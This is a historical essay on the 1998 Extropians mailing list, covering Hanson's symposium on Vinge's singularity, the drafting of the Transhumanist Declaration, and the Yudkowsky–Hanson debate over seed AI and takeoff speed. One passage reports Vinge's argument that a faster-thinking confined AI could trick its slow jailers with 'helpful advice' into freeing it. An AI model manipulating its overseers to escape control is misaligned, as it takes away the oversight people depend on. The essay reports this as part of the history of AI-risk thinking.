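# The Extropians mailing list in 1998: seed AI, the Vinge symposium and the Transhumanist Declaration

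## The list, its members and the symposium on Vinge's singularity

The Extropians list was an email discussion group, begun in 1991, for people who wanted to use science and technology to overcome human limits. Its subscribers wrote about longer lives, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), electronic money, space settlement and machines more intelligent than people, which they discussed years before AI safety existed as a field of research. In 1998 members of the list founded the World Transhumanist Association, drafted its Transhumanist Declaration, and argued over Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that would improve its own design. That September the economist Robin Hanson organised a two-week discussion on the list of the "singularity", an idea members took from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

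### The list and the Extropy Institute

The list took its name from Extropianism, Max More's philosophy of continual human improvement through reason and technology. More was a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to California. "Extropy", a play on entropy, was the movement's word for a system's intelligence, vitality and capacity for growth. According to Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute: New Mission Statement and Information*, dated the list to 1991, a year before the founding of the institute that came to own it, and called it the institute's most popular service.

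Transhumanism is the wider view that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits. Extropianism added political beliefs to it. One of More's principles was "spontaneous order", roughly the belief that good institutions grow out of voluntary dealings with nobody in charge, and many subscribers called themselves libertarians. When The Observer (1995) put the Extropians on its cover, its reporter found programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians crammed into an apartment in Culver City.

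In its first years the list was open only to institute members and other paying subscribers, most of whom knew one another. Burch (1998), in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures*, recalled that the institute had dropped the fee a little over three years earlier and that many strangers then joined. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, was horrified to learn from another subscriber that nobody had archived the early posts, and compared the loss to the burning of a great library. Even so, *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, an archive browser announced on the forum LessWrong in 2026, covers about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 a day.

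The list was busy enough to need rules, and its rule against debating fundamentals matters for reading the 1998 debates. In *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, McFadzean (1996), the list's manager, posted the welcome file he sent to new subscribers. Newcomers learned from it that the list was no place "for debating the basics", and that anyone who defended socialized medicine or a natural death at sixty could expect to be refuted and then ignored. In May 1998, More announced in *META: Extropians list to become two lists* (1998) that the list would split into an open list, where even "anti-Extropians" could argue about fundamentals, and a second list for institute members. The open list kept the old address, and the September discussion took place there.

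The magazine had meanwhile stopped appearing in print. More announced its web successor, *Extropy Online*, on 14 February in *EXTROPY ONLINE now open for reading* (1998). Ten weeks later he handed the editing to Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko and stayed on as editor-in-chief (More, 1998, *New Main Editor for Extropy Online*). Hanson meant to publish the best of the September posts in *Extropy Online*.

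Seven people matter for the arguments of that year:

- Max More was president of the institute and a sceptic about any overnight transformation of the world.
- Robin Hanson, an economist then on a health-policy fellowship at Berkeley, edited the symposium and argued in it.
- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in early 1998.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "seed AI", an AI, possibly far below human level, that can improve its own design and so grow into a superintelligence, meaning a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds. He turned 19 on the sixth day of the symposium, going by the birth date of 11 September 1979 in Yudkowsky (1999), in *PS: Eliezer is only nineteen years-old!!*. He then wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. He now holds that if anyone builds it everyone dies, a position he defended against More and others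 from the old list in an online debate that Mindplex reported in *An extropian festival* (2026).
- Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden, and in Bostrom's phrase a "walking encyclopedia".
- Hal Finney had taken part in the early development of the encryption program PGP, as CryptoCoinsNews noted in an article on the Extropian roots of Bitcoin.
- Dan Clemmensen was among the people Hanson invited to write on Vinge, though he sent no formal comment.

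### From Good's explosion to Vinge's singularity

The central idea dated from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how they could control it. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century.

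His argument gives the direction of change but not its speed. If each redesign is harder than the last, progress might be very slow, and much of the Extropians' debate in 1998 was about whether it would be.

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quoted Good's passage and complained that Good had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". Such a machine, Vinge wrote, would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge taught at San Diego State University and had prepared the essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored that March. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He named four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, computer interfaces so close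 that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He called the arrival of superhuman intelligence the singularity because at that point "our old models must be discarded". To fix the date, he added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's window rests mostly on hardware. He reported that participants at a 1992 workshop at the company Thinking Machines disagreed about how much computing a brain does. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years off, or 2002 to 2032, which is very close to Vinge's own window. A third group suspected that single neurons do far more than people had supposed, and that the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months to two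 years, a thousandfold gap closes in fifteen to twenty years and a ten-billionfold gap in fifty to sixty-six. Vinge's upper date therefore depends on the third group being wrong. He recognized this, and said that if they were right the singularity might never come, because hardware would level off if nobody could automate the design work needed for further progress.

Vinge used an analogy from evolution to argue that the change would be fast. Animals adapt about as quickly as natural selection can test variations, but people can imagine the results of an action without trying it, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that a mind running such simulations at machine speed would differ from us as much as we differ from the lower animals. The analogy makes a jump in the pace of problem-solving plausible, but it is weaker for problems whose answers depend on slow experiments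 in the outside world.

Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He doubted that speed alone could produce the second, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would yield one human insight. But he thought even a weakly superhuman mind would be impossible to confine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would feel like about half a minute to the jailers, and over some years the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. He also distrusted built-in rules, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able, and competition would favour builders who left them out. Competition was also his reason for rejecting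 legal bans, since a country that forbade the research would only ensure that someone else got there first.

Two other technologies came up repeatedly in the debates. Uploading means copying a human mind into a computer, where it could run faster than a brain. Bostrom described the steps: scanning a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps in thin slices under a microscope; reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan and combining that with models of how each type of neuron behaves; and running the result on a powerful computer. In its simplest form, uploading yields only weak superhumanity. The other technology was nanotechnology as described in Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which means manufacturing things by placing matter molecule by molecule. It was relevant because it was expected to provide enormous computing power and a way for a new mind to act quickly on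 the physical world. In his replies to the symposium, Vinge agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology alone would not bring a singularity, because the design problems would become too hard for human designers and progress would level off.

The passage to superintelligence could itself go quickly or slowly. A hard takeoff is a very fast one, at the extreme a matter of hours or days; a soft takeoff is slow enough for people to adapt to. Vinge expected the hard kind and hoped for the soft, which he called "ever so much safer". The case he feared most was a hard takeoff in the middle of an arms race, with two states spying on each other's programmes and taking bigger and bigger chances as the last hours ran down. On 16 September, in a post that Hanson forwarded to the list, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, ranked the outcomes as he would bet on them that week:

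1. a very hard takeoff out of "fine-grained" distributed computing, in which intelligence arises from huge numbers of small linked processes;
2. no singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complexity;
3. amplified human intelligence, tied with "Metaman", a gentle merging of people and machines into one global organism.

Vinge gave second place, a high ranking, to an outcome in which his best-known prediction fails. He had explained why in his replies, with a half-serious law he named Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. Under this law, the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each two-year doubling of hardware would improve software by the same small amount. He offered the law as what analysts in 2050 might say if the singularity had not happened, without asserting that it was true. He said he would see it as evidence that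 the singularity was on its way if engineers began to get results from large systems by non-deterministic, biological methods.

### Hanson's symposium

Hanson thought that people talked about the singularity a great deal but to little effect, because their conversations "rarely focus on any one topic long enough" for real criticism (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). He therefore organized a discussion of Vinge's version alone. He invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each on Vinge's writings, put the results on the web, and had Vinge reply to each commentator. On 17 August, he told the list that 13 had responded and that an open discussion would follow (Hanson 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*).

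The thirteen were:

- Gregory Benford and David Brin, both science-fiction writers;
- Damien Broderick, the Australian author of *The Spike*, a book on the singularity;
- Nick Bostrom, Alexander Chislenko, Robin Hanson, Max More, Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky;
- Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist;
- Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter and Damien Sullivan.

The 21 invitees who sent nothing include some of the people best placed to test the idea. Among them were Good, Drexler, Marvin Minsky, Freeman Dyson and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long. Hans Moravec, who is sometimes taken for a participant, was also invited but is not among the thirteen who contributed. His debate with Hanson that year took place in the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

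Few contributors to the symposium doubted that machines could reach human-level intelligence. Vinge remarked that, in his experience, this was the usual objection, but that the most common complaint here was about his unknowability claim, that nobody living before the singularity can understand the world after it. The symposium is therefore a good source of objections to his account of what follows superhuman intelligence, but a poor test of whether machines can reach human level.

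Vinge responded to thirteen critics, who had attacked different things, by reducing his concept to two points. The first is that superhuman intelligence "appears to be a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years. The second is that, once it exists, progress will take forms "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He repeated both points on 16 September and added that they left the shape of the post-human world quite open.

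Vinge's two points are much more modest than his 1993 essay. They include no dates and don't specify how fast the change would be. Vinge still believed in a hard takeoff, but a person could now accept his singularity in full and expect it to unfold over a century. "Less understandable" is also weaker than unknowable, though Vinge said his intuition still favoured the strong version. The two points are therefore easier to defend, and critics of the timetable had nothing in them to refute.

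The open discussion ran from 6 to 19 September. Vinge and the commentators received every message with "singularity" in its subject line, as Hanson (1998) had explained in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*. That message also included Vinge's warning that teaching might make his replies slow and brief. Readers could nominate posts for *Extropy Online* by forwarding them to Hanson marked "good". In his opening message, *Singularity discussion has begun*, Hanson (1998) promised to make clear whether he was writing as editor or as a participant. He asked people to settle what they were claiming before they argued about it, and to offer evidence "rather than just declaring our beliefs".

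Hanson had confined the debate to Vinge's concept because the singularity otherwise became "all things to all people". Yudkowsky objected to this restriction in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998). He replied that Vinge had only noticed the singularity, and that they should ask what would happen on Earth. He argued that anyone could look up facts about Earth, but only Vinge could say what he had meant, and Vinge was busy. As it turned out, Vinge said little, and Hanson conceded before the fortnight was over that the narrow focus was a mistake.

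Hanson put fifteen of the posts on the web. Four are his own, two each are by Finney, Sullivan, Vinge and Yudkowsky, and one each is by Broderick, Porter and a subscriber named Michael Lorrey. The selection is useful, but Hanson took part in the dispute, and the list's archive is a better guide to how the argument went. More and Natasha Vita-More later included written comments from the symposium as a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader*. "A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept" (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints eight of the thirteen: those by Brin, Broderick, Bostrom, Chislenko, Hanson, More, Nielsen and Sandberg. It omits Yudkowsky's, the only contribution whose author declared that his first allegiance was to the singularity rather than to humanity.

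## The World Transhumanist Association and the Transhumanist Declaration

On 2 February 1998, seven months before the Vinge symposium, Nick Bostrom invited the Extropians list to help build a World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom (1998), in *Announcement*, gave its aim as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". The association would promote research and reasoned debate, and tell the public about "the benefits, but also the risks" of technologies that people hoped would overcome their biological limits. Bostrom wrote the mission statement in the present tense, as if the association already published a *Journal of Transhumanism* and organised conferences, but its website was still under construction and it had no logo. Membership was free, and he mainly wanted people to look after web pages, help with the graphics and set up mailing lists.

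His co-founder, David Pearce, was a British utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the happiness and suffering they cause. In late 1995 Pearce had written *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto for using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all living things. When Mitchell Porter, later one of Vinge's thirteen commentators, told him that its ideas were transhumanist, Pearce doubted it. He recalled in *Transhumanism 2017* (Pearce and Maitreya One, 2017) that he preferred "a welfare state for bunny rabbits" and associated transhumanism with "libertarian free-market fundamentalism".

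Bostrom, then a graduate student at the London School of Economics, emailed Pearce some objections to the manifesto in 1997 and persuaded him. In *Interview with Nick Bostrom and David Pearce* (Lomeña, 2007), Pearce says that he in turn "harangued" Bostrom into getting a website, and Bostrom's 1998 posts do end with the address of a page on Pearce's site. Bostrom did most of the organising visible on the list. He wrote the announcement, recruited helpers, circulated drafts and answered critics. Pearce commented on the Declaration and contributed to the association's other founding document, a long set of frequently asked questions (FAQ).

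### A second organisation

In his 2005 history, Bostrom explained why he and Pearce had not worked through the Extropy Institute. They wanted an organization for transhumanists "across the political spectrum", and a more academically respectable movement, free of the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in its earlier gatherings. Pearce's hesitation is good evidence for the political reason. The Extropians' welcome file, which included a warning to defenders of socialized medicine, is unlikely to have reassured him.

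More agreed that transhumanism was broader than his own philosophy. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), subtitled "A Transhumanist Declaration", presented Extropianism as one "brand" of transhumanist thinking. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) described "a tense initial reception from the extropians", but the early posts were friendlier. Within three days the artist Natasha Vita-More, Max More's wife, had congratulated Bostrom on the list ("Impact away!"), and she and More both later commented on the Declaration. Hughes also misdated the founding to 1997 and the first published drafts to 1999, when both dated from 1998. He reported that the Extropy Institute had formally affiliated with the association by 2002.

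### From principles to declaration

An organisation open to every political view needed a statement that all its members could accept. Discussion began on the association's "action list", an email list that anyone could join by filling in the membership form and ticking a box, as Bostrom explained to a subscriber named Thom Quinn. On 27 March he took the result to the Extropians. Bostrom (1998), in *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, set out seven clauses and asked for comments:

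1. Technology will radically change humanity, and may make it possible to redesign such things as ageing, suffering and the limits of "human and artificial intellects".
2. People should make a serious effort to understand these developments.
3. Openness to new technology offers a better chance of benefiting from it than bans do.
4. Those who wish to extend their mental and physical capacities have a moral right to do so.
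5. It would be tragic if technophobia blocked the benefits, and also tragic if intelligent life died out in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies.
6. People need forums for rational debate, and a social order that can carry out responsible decisions.
7. Transhumanists support scientific humanism, and most believe in individual freedom, but transhumanism is "politically neutral".

Tom Morrow, More's co-founder at *Extropy*, replied two days later in *Re: Transhumanist Principles 2.1* that most of the clauses were not principles (Morrow, 1998). The first was a prediction, the sixth was a call to action, and the fifth, with its "on the other hand", sounded to him like policy. He suggested calling the document a declaration. His only substantive objection was to the claim of neutrality. He argued that anyone who meant the earlier clauses would have to condemn a political movement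 that banned scientific research, and he proposed saying only that transhumanism supported no particular politician or party.

Bostrom took up both suggestions the next morning. His new clause 7 kept the word "neutral" but explained it as not supporting any party, politician or platform. His answer about party politics also introduced the Declaration's broadest moral commitment, which Morrow had not asked for. It said that transhumanists would "advocate the well-being of all sentience", whether in artificial intellects, humans, other animals or extraterrestrials. Hughes presumed that this commitment came from Pearce, which fits Pearce's views, but Bostrom did not say whose idea it was.

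Two more subscribers attacked the clause that day. Chislenko wanted transhumanism to be "still farther from neutral". He argued that few regimes would tolerate unlimited growth and that a transhumanist should "oppose or flee" those that would not. Lee Daniel Crocker, who described his own libertarian rationalism as a fundamentalist religion, called claims of neutrality "at best meaningless, at worst dishonest".

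On 8 April, twelve days after the first posting, Bostrom (1998), in *Transhumanist Declaration*, announced the version that "will have to do for now" and gave its web address. Its wording was probably the same as, or close to, the text Hughes printed in 2002. Hughes's text has phrases from the spring of 1998, such as "ill-motivated technophobia" and "possible extraterrestrial species", which are missing from the 2002 version that Bostrom appended to his history. Hughes's text no longer has the word "neutral" or the remark about individual freedom. It keeps the statement that transhumanism "does not support any particular party, politician or political platform", which is very nearly Morrow's suggestion. Chislenko could accept that, since a person can oppose a ban on research without joining a party.

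### Whether faster is better

In the same post, Bostrom asked how people explained transhumanism when someone asked what it was. He used to call it the philosophy "that we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations". He now preferred a sentence based on one by Sandberg, who had been arguing against a subscriber's proposal to define transhumanism as transcending every human boundary. Sandberg had pointed out that this definition would include Scientologists. Bostrom's new sentence combined a forecast that technology will dramatically transform the human condition with a value judgement that "it is a good thing to use rational methods" to overcome biological limits.

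More had written a definition in 1990 and saw no need for another. He objected that a dramatic transformation might turn people into "mindless drones". Bostrom thought leaving this possibility open was a virtue of the new definition. He replied that if success were certain, transhumanists could "spend the rest of our days drinking cocktails".

More then offered a revised definition, which he also meant to send to the *Oxford English Dictionary*, whose editors were considering the word. It defined transhumanism as any philosophy of life that seeks "the acceleration of our development" beyond present human limits by rational means. Bostrom liked the sound of it but objected to "acceleration". He argued that the best speed depends on a trade-off between drawbacks, benefits and risks. Someone who feared nanotechnology, and wanted to delay it until there were defences against it, could still be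 "a perfect transhumanist". He granted that every month of delay would mean an enormous amount of misery, but he thought that arriving at all was much more important than arriving a couple of years sooner. He proposed "advance" in place of "accelerate".

Bostrom was defending a place for caution within transhumanism, and his argument succeeds at that. It is incomplete as a case for slowing down, because delay is only worthwhile if it increases safety, and it may not if a rival gets there first, as Vinge feared.

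A subscriber named Keith Elis proposed a variant under which a philosophy had to succeed in accelerating development to count as transhumanist. Bostrom pointed out that an opponent of technology would then be a transhumanist if their book was bad enough to provoke a backlash, while the people on the list might not be if they were unlucky.

### The twenty-two authors

The official text, *The Transhumanist Declaration* by Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998), lists 22 names, which seem to have been added as people sent in comments. The first twelve are the people Bostrom had thanked for comments on 27 March, in the same order. (He thanked thirteen, but "Doug Bailey" and "Doug Baily Jr." are probably one person.) Next come Morrow, Chislenko and Crocker, in the order in which they posted their objections. Elis and Quinn follow, and Bostrom is last. A listed author may therefore have contributed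 a sentence or only a complaint.

The group included More, Vita-More and Morrow from the Extropian side, as well as Pearce and Sandberg. One contributor appears only as "den Otter", and Vita-More seems to have been the only woman. Hanson, Yudkowsky and Finney are not listed as contributors.

The posts suggest that the Declaration was drafted by email. Bostrom described a discussion on one mailing list, took the draft to another and collected objections there. Some later accounts say the drafters met in person. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity+ and the Transhumanist Declaration*, philosophers and scientists drafted the text "at a gathering" of the World Transhumanist Association, though another version of the page mentions no gathering. The mistake may have come from TransVision 98, a European meeting that transhumanists held that year.

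In *WTA Update 3*, Bostrom (1999) told members that a central mailing list was great for theoretical discussion but "not so good for practical planning", and he urged them to form local groups. In February 1999 the association had 466 members, up from 275 the previous October, and had finished its 15,000-word FAQ with help from more than fifty people. Its journal had published a survey of attitudes to cryonics and the debate between Moravec and Hanson. By 2002, according to Hughes, the association had about 1,500 basic members and an elected board, and its journal had been renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

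### What the drafters changed

The Declaration changed little between March and April 1998, apart from its last clause. Humanity+, the association's successor, adopted a much more thorough revision in 2009.

| Subject | Draft of 27 March 1998 | Declaration of 1998 | Text of 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Technology will "radically" change humanity | Unchanged | Humanity "stands to be profoundly affected" |
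| Research | "Serious effort" to understand what is coming | "Systematic research" | Research, with deliberation on how to reduce risks and speed up benefits |
| Bans | Openness works better than prohibition | Unchanged | No such clause |
| Enhancement | A moral right, including more "control over nature" | More control over "their own lives" | "Wide personal choice", with examples from memory aids to cryonics |
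| Catastrophe | Half of clause 5 | Unchanged | All of clause 3 and parts of clauses 4 and 5 |
| Moral concern | Scientific humanism | The well-being of all sentience | All sentience, and duties to future generations |
| Politics | "Politically neutral" | No party, politician or platform | Policy should respect individual rights and show solidarity |

In 1998 the drafters balanced the danger of extinction against the danger of technophobia, giving each one sentence. Hughes thought even this set them apart from the Extropians, who in his view generally dismissed talk of catastrophe. But Morrow, as Extropian as anyone on the list, found the clause reasonable and objected only that it did not sound like a principle.

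Bostrom went further in his own essay, *What is Transhumanism?* (1998, lightly revised in 2001). He called the risks "as enormous as the potential benefits" and named the extinction of intelligent life as one possible future. His main example was nanotechnology in the hands of terrorists. He listed superintelligent machines first among the possibilities but mentioned no danger from them.

The 1998 Declaration has the same gap. It mentions artificial minds twice, as minds whose limits people might remove and as possible objects of moral concern, but never as a threat. In his 2005 history, Bostrom wrote that building a machine capable of destroying the human race, without a thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features, could count as a crime against humanity. Yet the 2009 text still does not name AI among the dangers. It refers to serious risks "especially from the misuse of new technologies",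 but a machine that acted against its makers' wishes would not be a case of misuse in the ordinary sense.

The sentience clause changed subtly between the 1998 and 2009 versions. The 1998 version referred to sentience "whether in artificial intellects, humans, non-human animals" or extraterrestrials, so a machine counted if it could feel. The 2009 version listed the beings themselves, including "any future artificial intellects", as if all of them would be sentient. Pearce, who has cited the clause with pride, would reject that assumption. He told Maitreya One that digital computers would always be "insentient zombies".

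Hughes read the clause as a commitment to utilitarianism, but it is weaker than that, because a person can care about the well-being of every sentient creature without holding that a larger gain to others justifies one creature's loss. That is presumably why individualists such as More and Crocker could sign it. The clause also leaves open what to do if the interests of humans and of a superintelligence conflict, a question that became pressing in September, when Yudkowsky put the singularity ahead of humanity.

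In *Transhumanism 2025* (Sussan, 2025), Pearce said that the association was the movement's overarching organisation for the first decade of the century and that the movement has since splintered. Near the end of that decade, the Declaration's revisers dropped the complaint about technophobia and the argument against bans. They called reducing "existential risks" an urgent priority that deserved heavy funding, taking the term from the title of a 2002 paper by Bostrom in the association's journal. The Humanity+ board adopted their text in March 2009.

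## Seed AI and the speed of self-improvement

Yudkowsky's symposium comment divided the singularity into two stages. In the first, technology makes some people more intelligent, and they develop better technology. He thought this loop might run for a generation. Near the end, the enhanced minds write a "seed AI", which he expected to take less than a year. The second stage begins when the program starts rewriting itself, and he thought it could take "a fraction of a second".

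Yudkowsky defended the program's low starting point by saying that "an acorn is not a tree". In November 1999 he told the list that he had invented the term "seed AI", which he defined as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. He didn't think the first stage was strictly necessary. He told Finney that surgical enhancement would take years and work properly only if it began in infancy, so he expected the singularity to come from AI.

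### How a seed AI would improve itself

Yudkowsky worked out the details in response to Max More, who had written that he had "no doubt" about human-level AI but did not see why superintelligence should follow at once. Yudkowsky thought this was the best objection anyone had raised. He began listing the properties of a seed AI that bore on it, and realised that he was writing a separate work. On 7 September, in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998) announced a design document that was already 210 kilobytes long and about half finished.

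Yudkowsky (1998) made the argument about speed in a companion essay, *Singularity Analysis*, which relates three quantities. Power is the computing available to the program, intelligence is what the program can do, and efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power. A more intelligent program can write better code for itself, which raises its efficiency, and so its intelligence, without new hardware.

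Whether this continues depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. Suppose the first improvement is worth 10 points and each improvement allows another that is half as large. The gains are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which add up to only 20. Yudkowsky called this a bottleneck. If each improvement instead allows another that is at least as large, the program keeps improving until it reaches some outside limit. He called the level at which this begins the Transcend Point.

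He guessed that the last big bottleneck would be architecture, the overall design of the program. A program that doesn't understand its own architecture can only polish the parts it already has. He cited as a precedent EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat whose rules of thumb could modify other rules of thumb, but that could not program itself to handle new subjects. He thought a seed AI that got past this bottleneck would go through human level quickly, because a machine with human abilities would have machine abilities too. He imagined a Garry Kasparov who could pause for a fraction of a second while the chess computer Deep Blue checked a million moves for him.

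Yudkowsky also offered an argument for More's position. All humans have roughly similar intelligence, which might be because there is a bottleneck at exactly that level. He replied that evolution and genes wire human brains, so people have never been able to use their intelligence to redesign it. He still allowed that a seed AI might stay at human level for up to ten years. In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the list that his best guess was "a bottleneck followed by a sharp snap upwards".

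The next day Yudkowsky reduced the argument to its strongest part. He argued that each gain either is enough to sustain the reaction or isn't, so improvement should come in snaps and stops, with little steady progress in between. This is a reasonable argument that improvement will continue once it is self-sustaining, but it doesn't establish how long each round takes. A self-sustaining process can still be slow if every round needs a month of testing or a new chip factory. Yudkowsky conceded this when he wrote that people might be able to watch the snap "in slow motion".

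### The doubling argument

On 18 September Hanson told the list that the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth was a passage in *Staring into the Singularity*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky. It starts from the observation that human researchers double the speed of computers about every two years. Around 2035, on that trend, computers match human minds, and they take over the research. They need two years for the first doubling. They now think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, and the next in six months. The total time is

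2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After ten doublings, the computers are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and less than a day and a half of the four years remains. The infinitely many doublings still to come all fit into that time.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. Hanson argued that if more thinking shortened the doubling time in proportion, the effect should already be visible. The world's population had tripled since 1930, and doubling times had not shortened to match. He believed they had not shortened in proportion to the number of people working on computer hardware either, though he had no figures and asked if anyone else did. He did not expect that hiring twice as many researchers the next year would halve the doubling time.

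This is good evidence about the effect of adding researchers, but weaker evidence about the effect of making them think faster. Twice as many people have to divide up the work, and some of it must be done in sequence. One researcher who thinks twice as fast avoids that problem, although experiments and factories still take as long as before.

Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commentators, objected that the researchers in the story had never been "constant, unenhanced minds". Engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. That loop had produced steady exponential growth for decades, and Sullivan saw no reason for it to become explosive.

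Yudkowsky replied the same afternoon that the passage illustrated positive feedback and that he did not consider the scenario plausible. He had called the argument from Moore's law "specious" the day before. He wanted the example to show that once machines affect the speed of research, past human progress is no longer a guide to its pace. He himself expected a singularity because "I, personally, think I can do it." With a brain's worth of computing power and a Manhattan Project to help him, he thought he could have a transhuman intelligence running within five years, and the singularity would come between an hour and a year later. Hanson could not check this because the design existed only as an unfinished document.

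### Whether each gain is harder than the last

Hanson objected to a picture he thought many people had in mind, in which an engineer redesigns itself to be 1 percent smarter and that task stays equally hard however smart the engineer becomes. He argued that people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and later years add less. Factory workers get faster with practice, but their gains shrink over time. Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' design tasks had become harder too.

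A simple example, which comes from none of the 1998 posts, shows how much depends on this. Suppose a program's ability starts at 1, each improvement raises it by 1 percent, and the first improvement takes a time T. If all improvements are equally hard, each takes T divided by the program's current ability. The total time for infinitely many of them is

T × (1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + …) = 101T.

If difficulty instead rises in step with ability, the two cancel out. Every improvement takes T, and growth is exponential. With T set at one week, the possibilities look like this:

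| Difficulty of the next 1% gain | First doubling | Second doubling | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 51 weeks | 25 weeks | No limit to ability by week 101 |
| Rises in step with ability | 70 weeks | 70 weeks | Exponential growth |
| Rises with the square of ability | 101 weeks | 202 weeks | Growth in a straight line |

Hanson had to show that improvements get harder fast enough to prevent runaway growth. If their difficulty grows more slowly than the program's ability (say, with the square root of ability), that ability still grows without limit in a finite time. Yudkowsky had to show that difficulty doesn't grow too fast. Nobody had measured how fast it grows for a program that rewrites itself, because no program did so in the way he described.

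Hanson's second argument was that a gain in intelligence makes some kinds of work cheaper, which raises the world's output once but does not make it grow faster afterwards. If an economy growing at 3 percent a year becomes 20 percent more productive, it is 20 percent larger and goes on growing at 3 percent. The argument is strong against the idea that faster thinking must mean faster growth, but weaker against a seed AI, which is supposed to make a long series of gains, each helping with the next. Hanson allowed that growth rates might rise with the size of the economy, but he pointed out that this would have been happening for millennia and so was already part of the historical trend.

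Hanson thought the central issue was timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that almost anything might happen in a billion years, but Vinge expected it within a few years. Hanson read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that the rate of progress had hardly changed over the last century even though computers had become vastly faster.

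Finney answered that the world's computers still had too little power, compared with all its brains, to make much difference, but that they would dominate the total in a few decades. Hanson replied that even if he granted this, he got an economy that doubled perhaps every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge. Such an economy would grow by 41 percent a year, far faster than the world economy ever has.

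### A few big insights or many small ones

A seed AI might find the missing ideas suddenly if AI needs only a handful, but one program working alone has a long job if AI needs a great many. Hanson took the second view. He thought growth came mainly from the accumulation of small improvements made together by a whole economy. Yudkowsky thought the history of AI consisted of "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures".

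Hanson proposed that, as a test, Yudkowsky write on one short page the half a dozen insights that supposedly accounted for most of the progress in AI. If the claim was right, anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Hanson added that Lenat had drawn the opposite lesson from EURISKO. Lenat believed researchers had already found most of the big wins, and had gone on to CYC, a project to collect huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge.

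Yudkowsky's list had five entries of about a sentence each, including EURISKO and neural networks, the latter summed up as catching a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He also wrote that "Lenat's wrong" and that Cyc had failed all its major goals. In defense of the short entries, he said that general relativity also fits into two sentences and takes years to understand. The comparison is fair, but it partly supports Hanson's position, because if a big insight is useful only to someone with years of background, the background matters too.

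A subscriber named John Clark asked what would happen if AI did need a billion small insights but the rate of discovery rose astronomically. Hanson said he would need to hear a reason to expect that. Clark's question was a good one, because the speed of progress depends on how quickly insights are found as well as how many are needed. Yudkowsky's list has held up better than his critics might have expected, since neural networks are the basis of today's leading AI systems. But that took decades of hardware improvements and a very large number of smaller refinements.

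The two men also disagreed about what could count as evidence. Yudkowsky had cited the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons. Hanson replied that such breakthroughs had changed growth rates rather than levels, and that the number of Cro-Magnons had not risen a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had improved humans from outside, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. He wrote this as y′ = P(y), meaning that the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. He then offered to bet all his worldly possessions that a real seed AI would not follow the equation.

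Hanson had listed ten processes, from the growth of cities to the domestication of animals, and asked Yudkowsky which he would accept as relevant analogies. "None, of course," Yudkowsky replied on 17 September, because he had a design to reason from. He was right that nothing on the list rewrites its own source code. But he had used the history of AI as evidence himself nine days earlier, and without such history his forecast rested only on his own judgement of a program that nobody had run.

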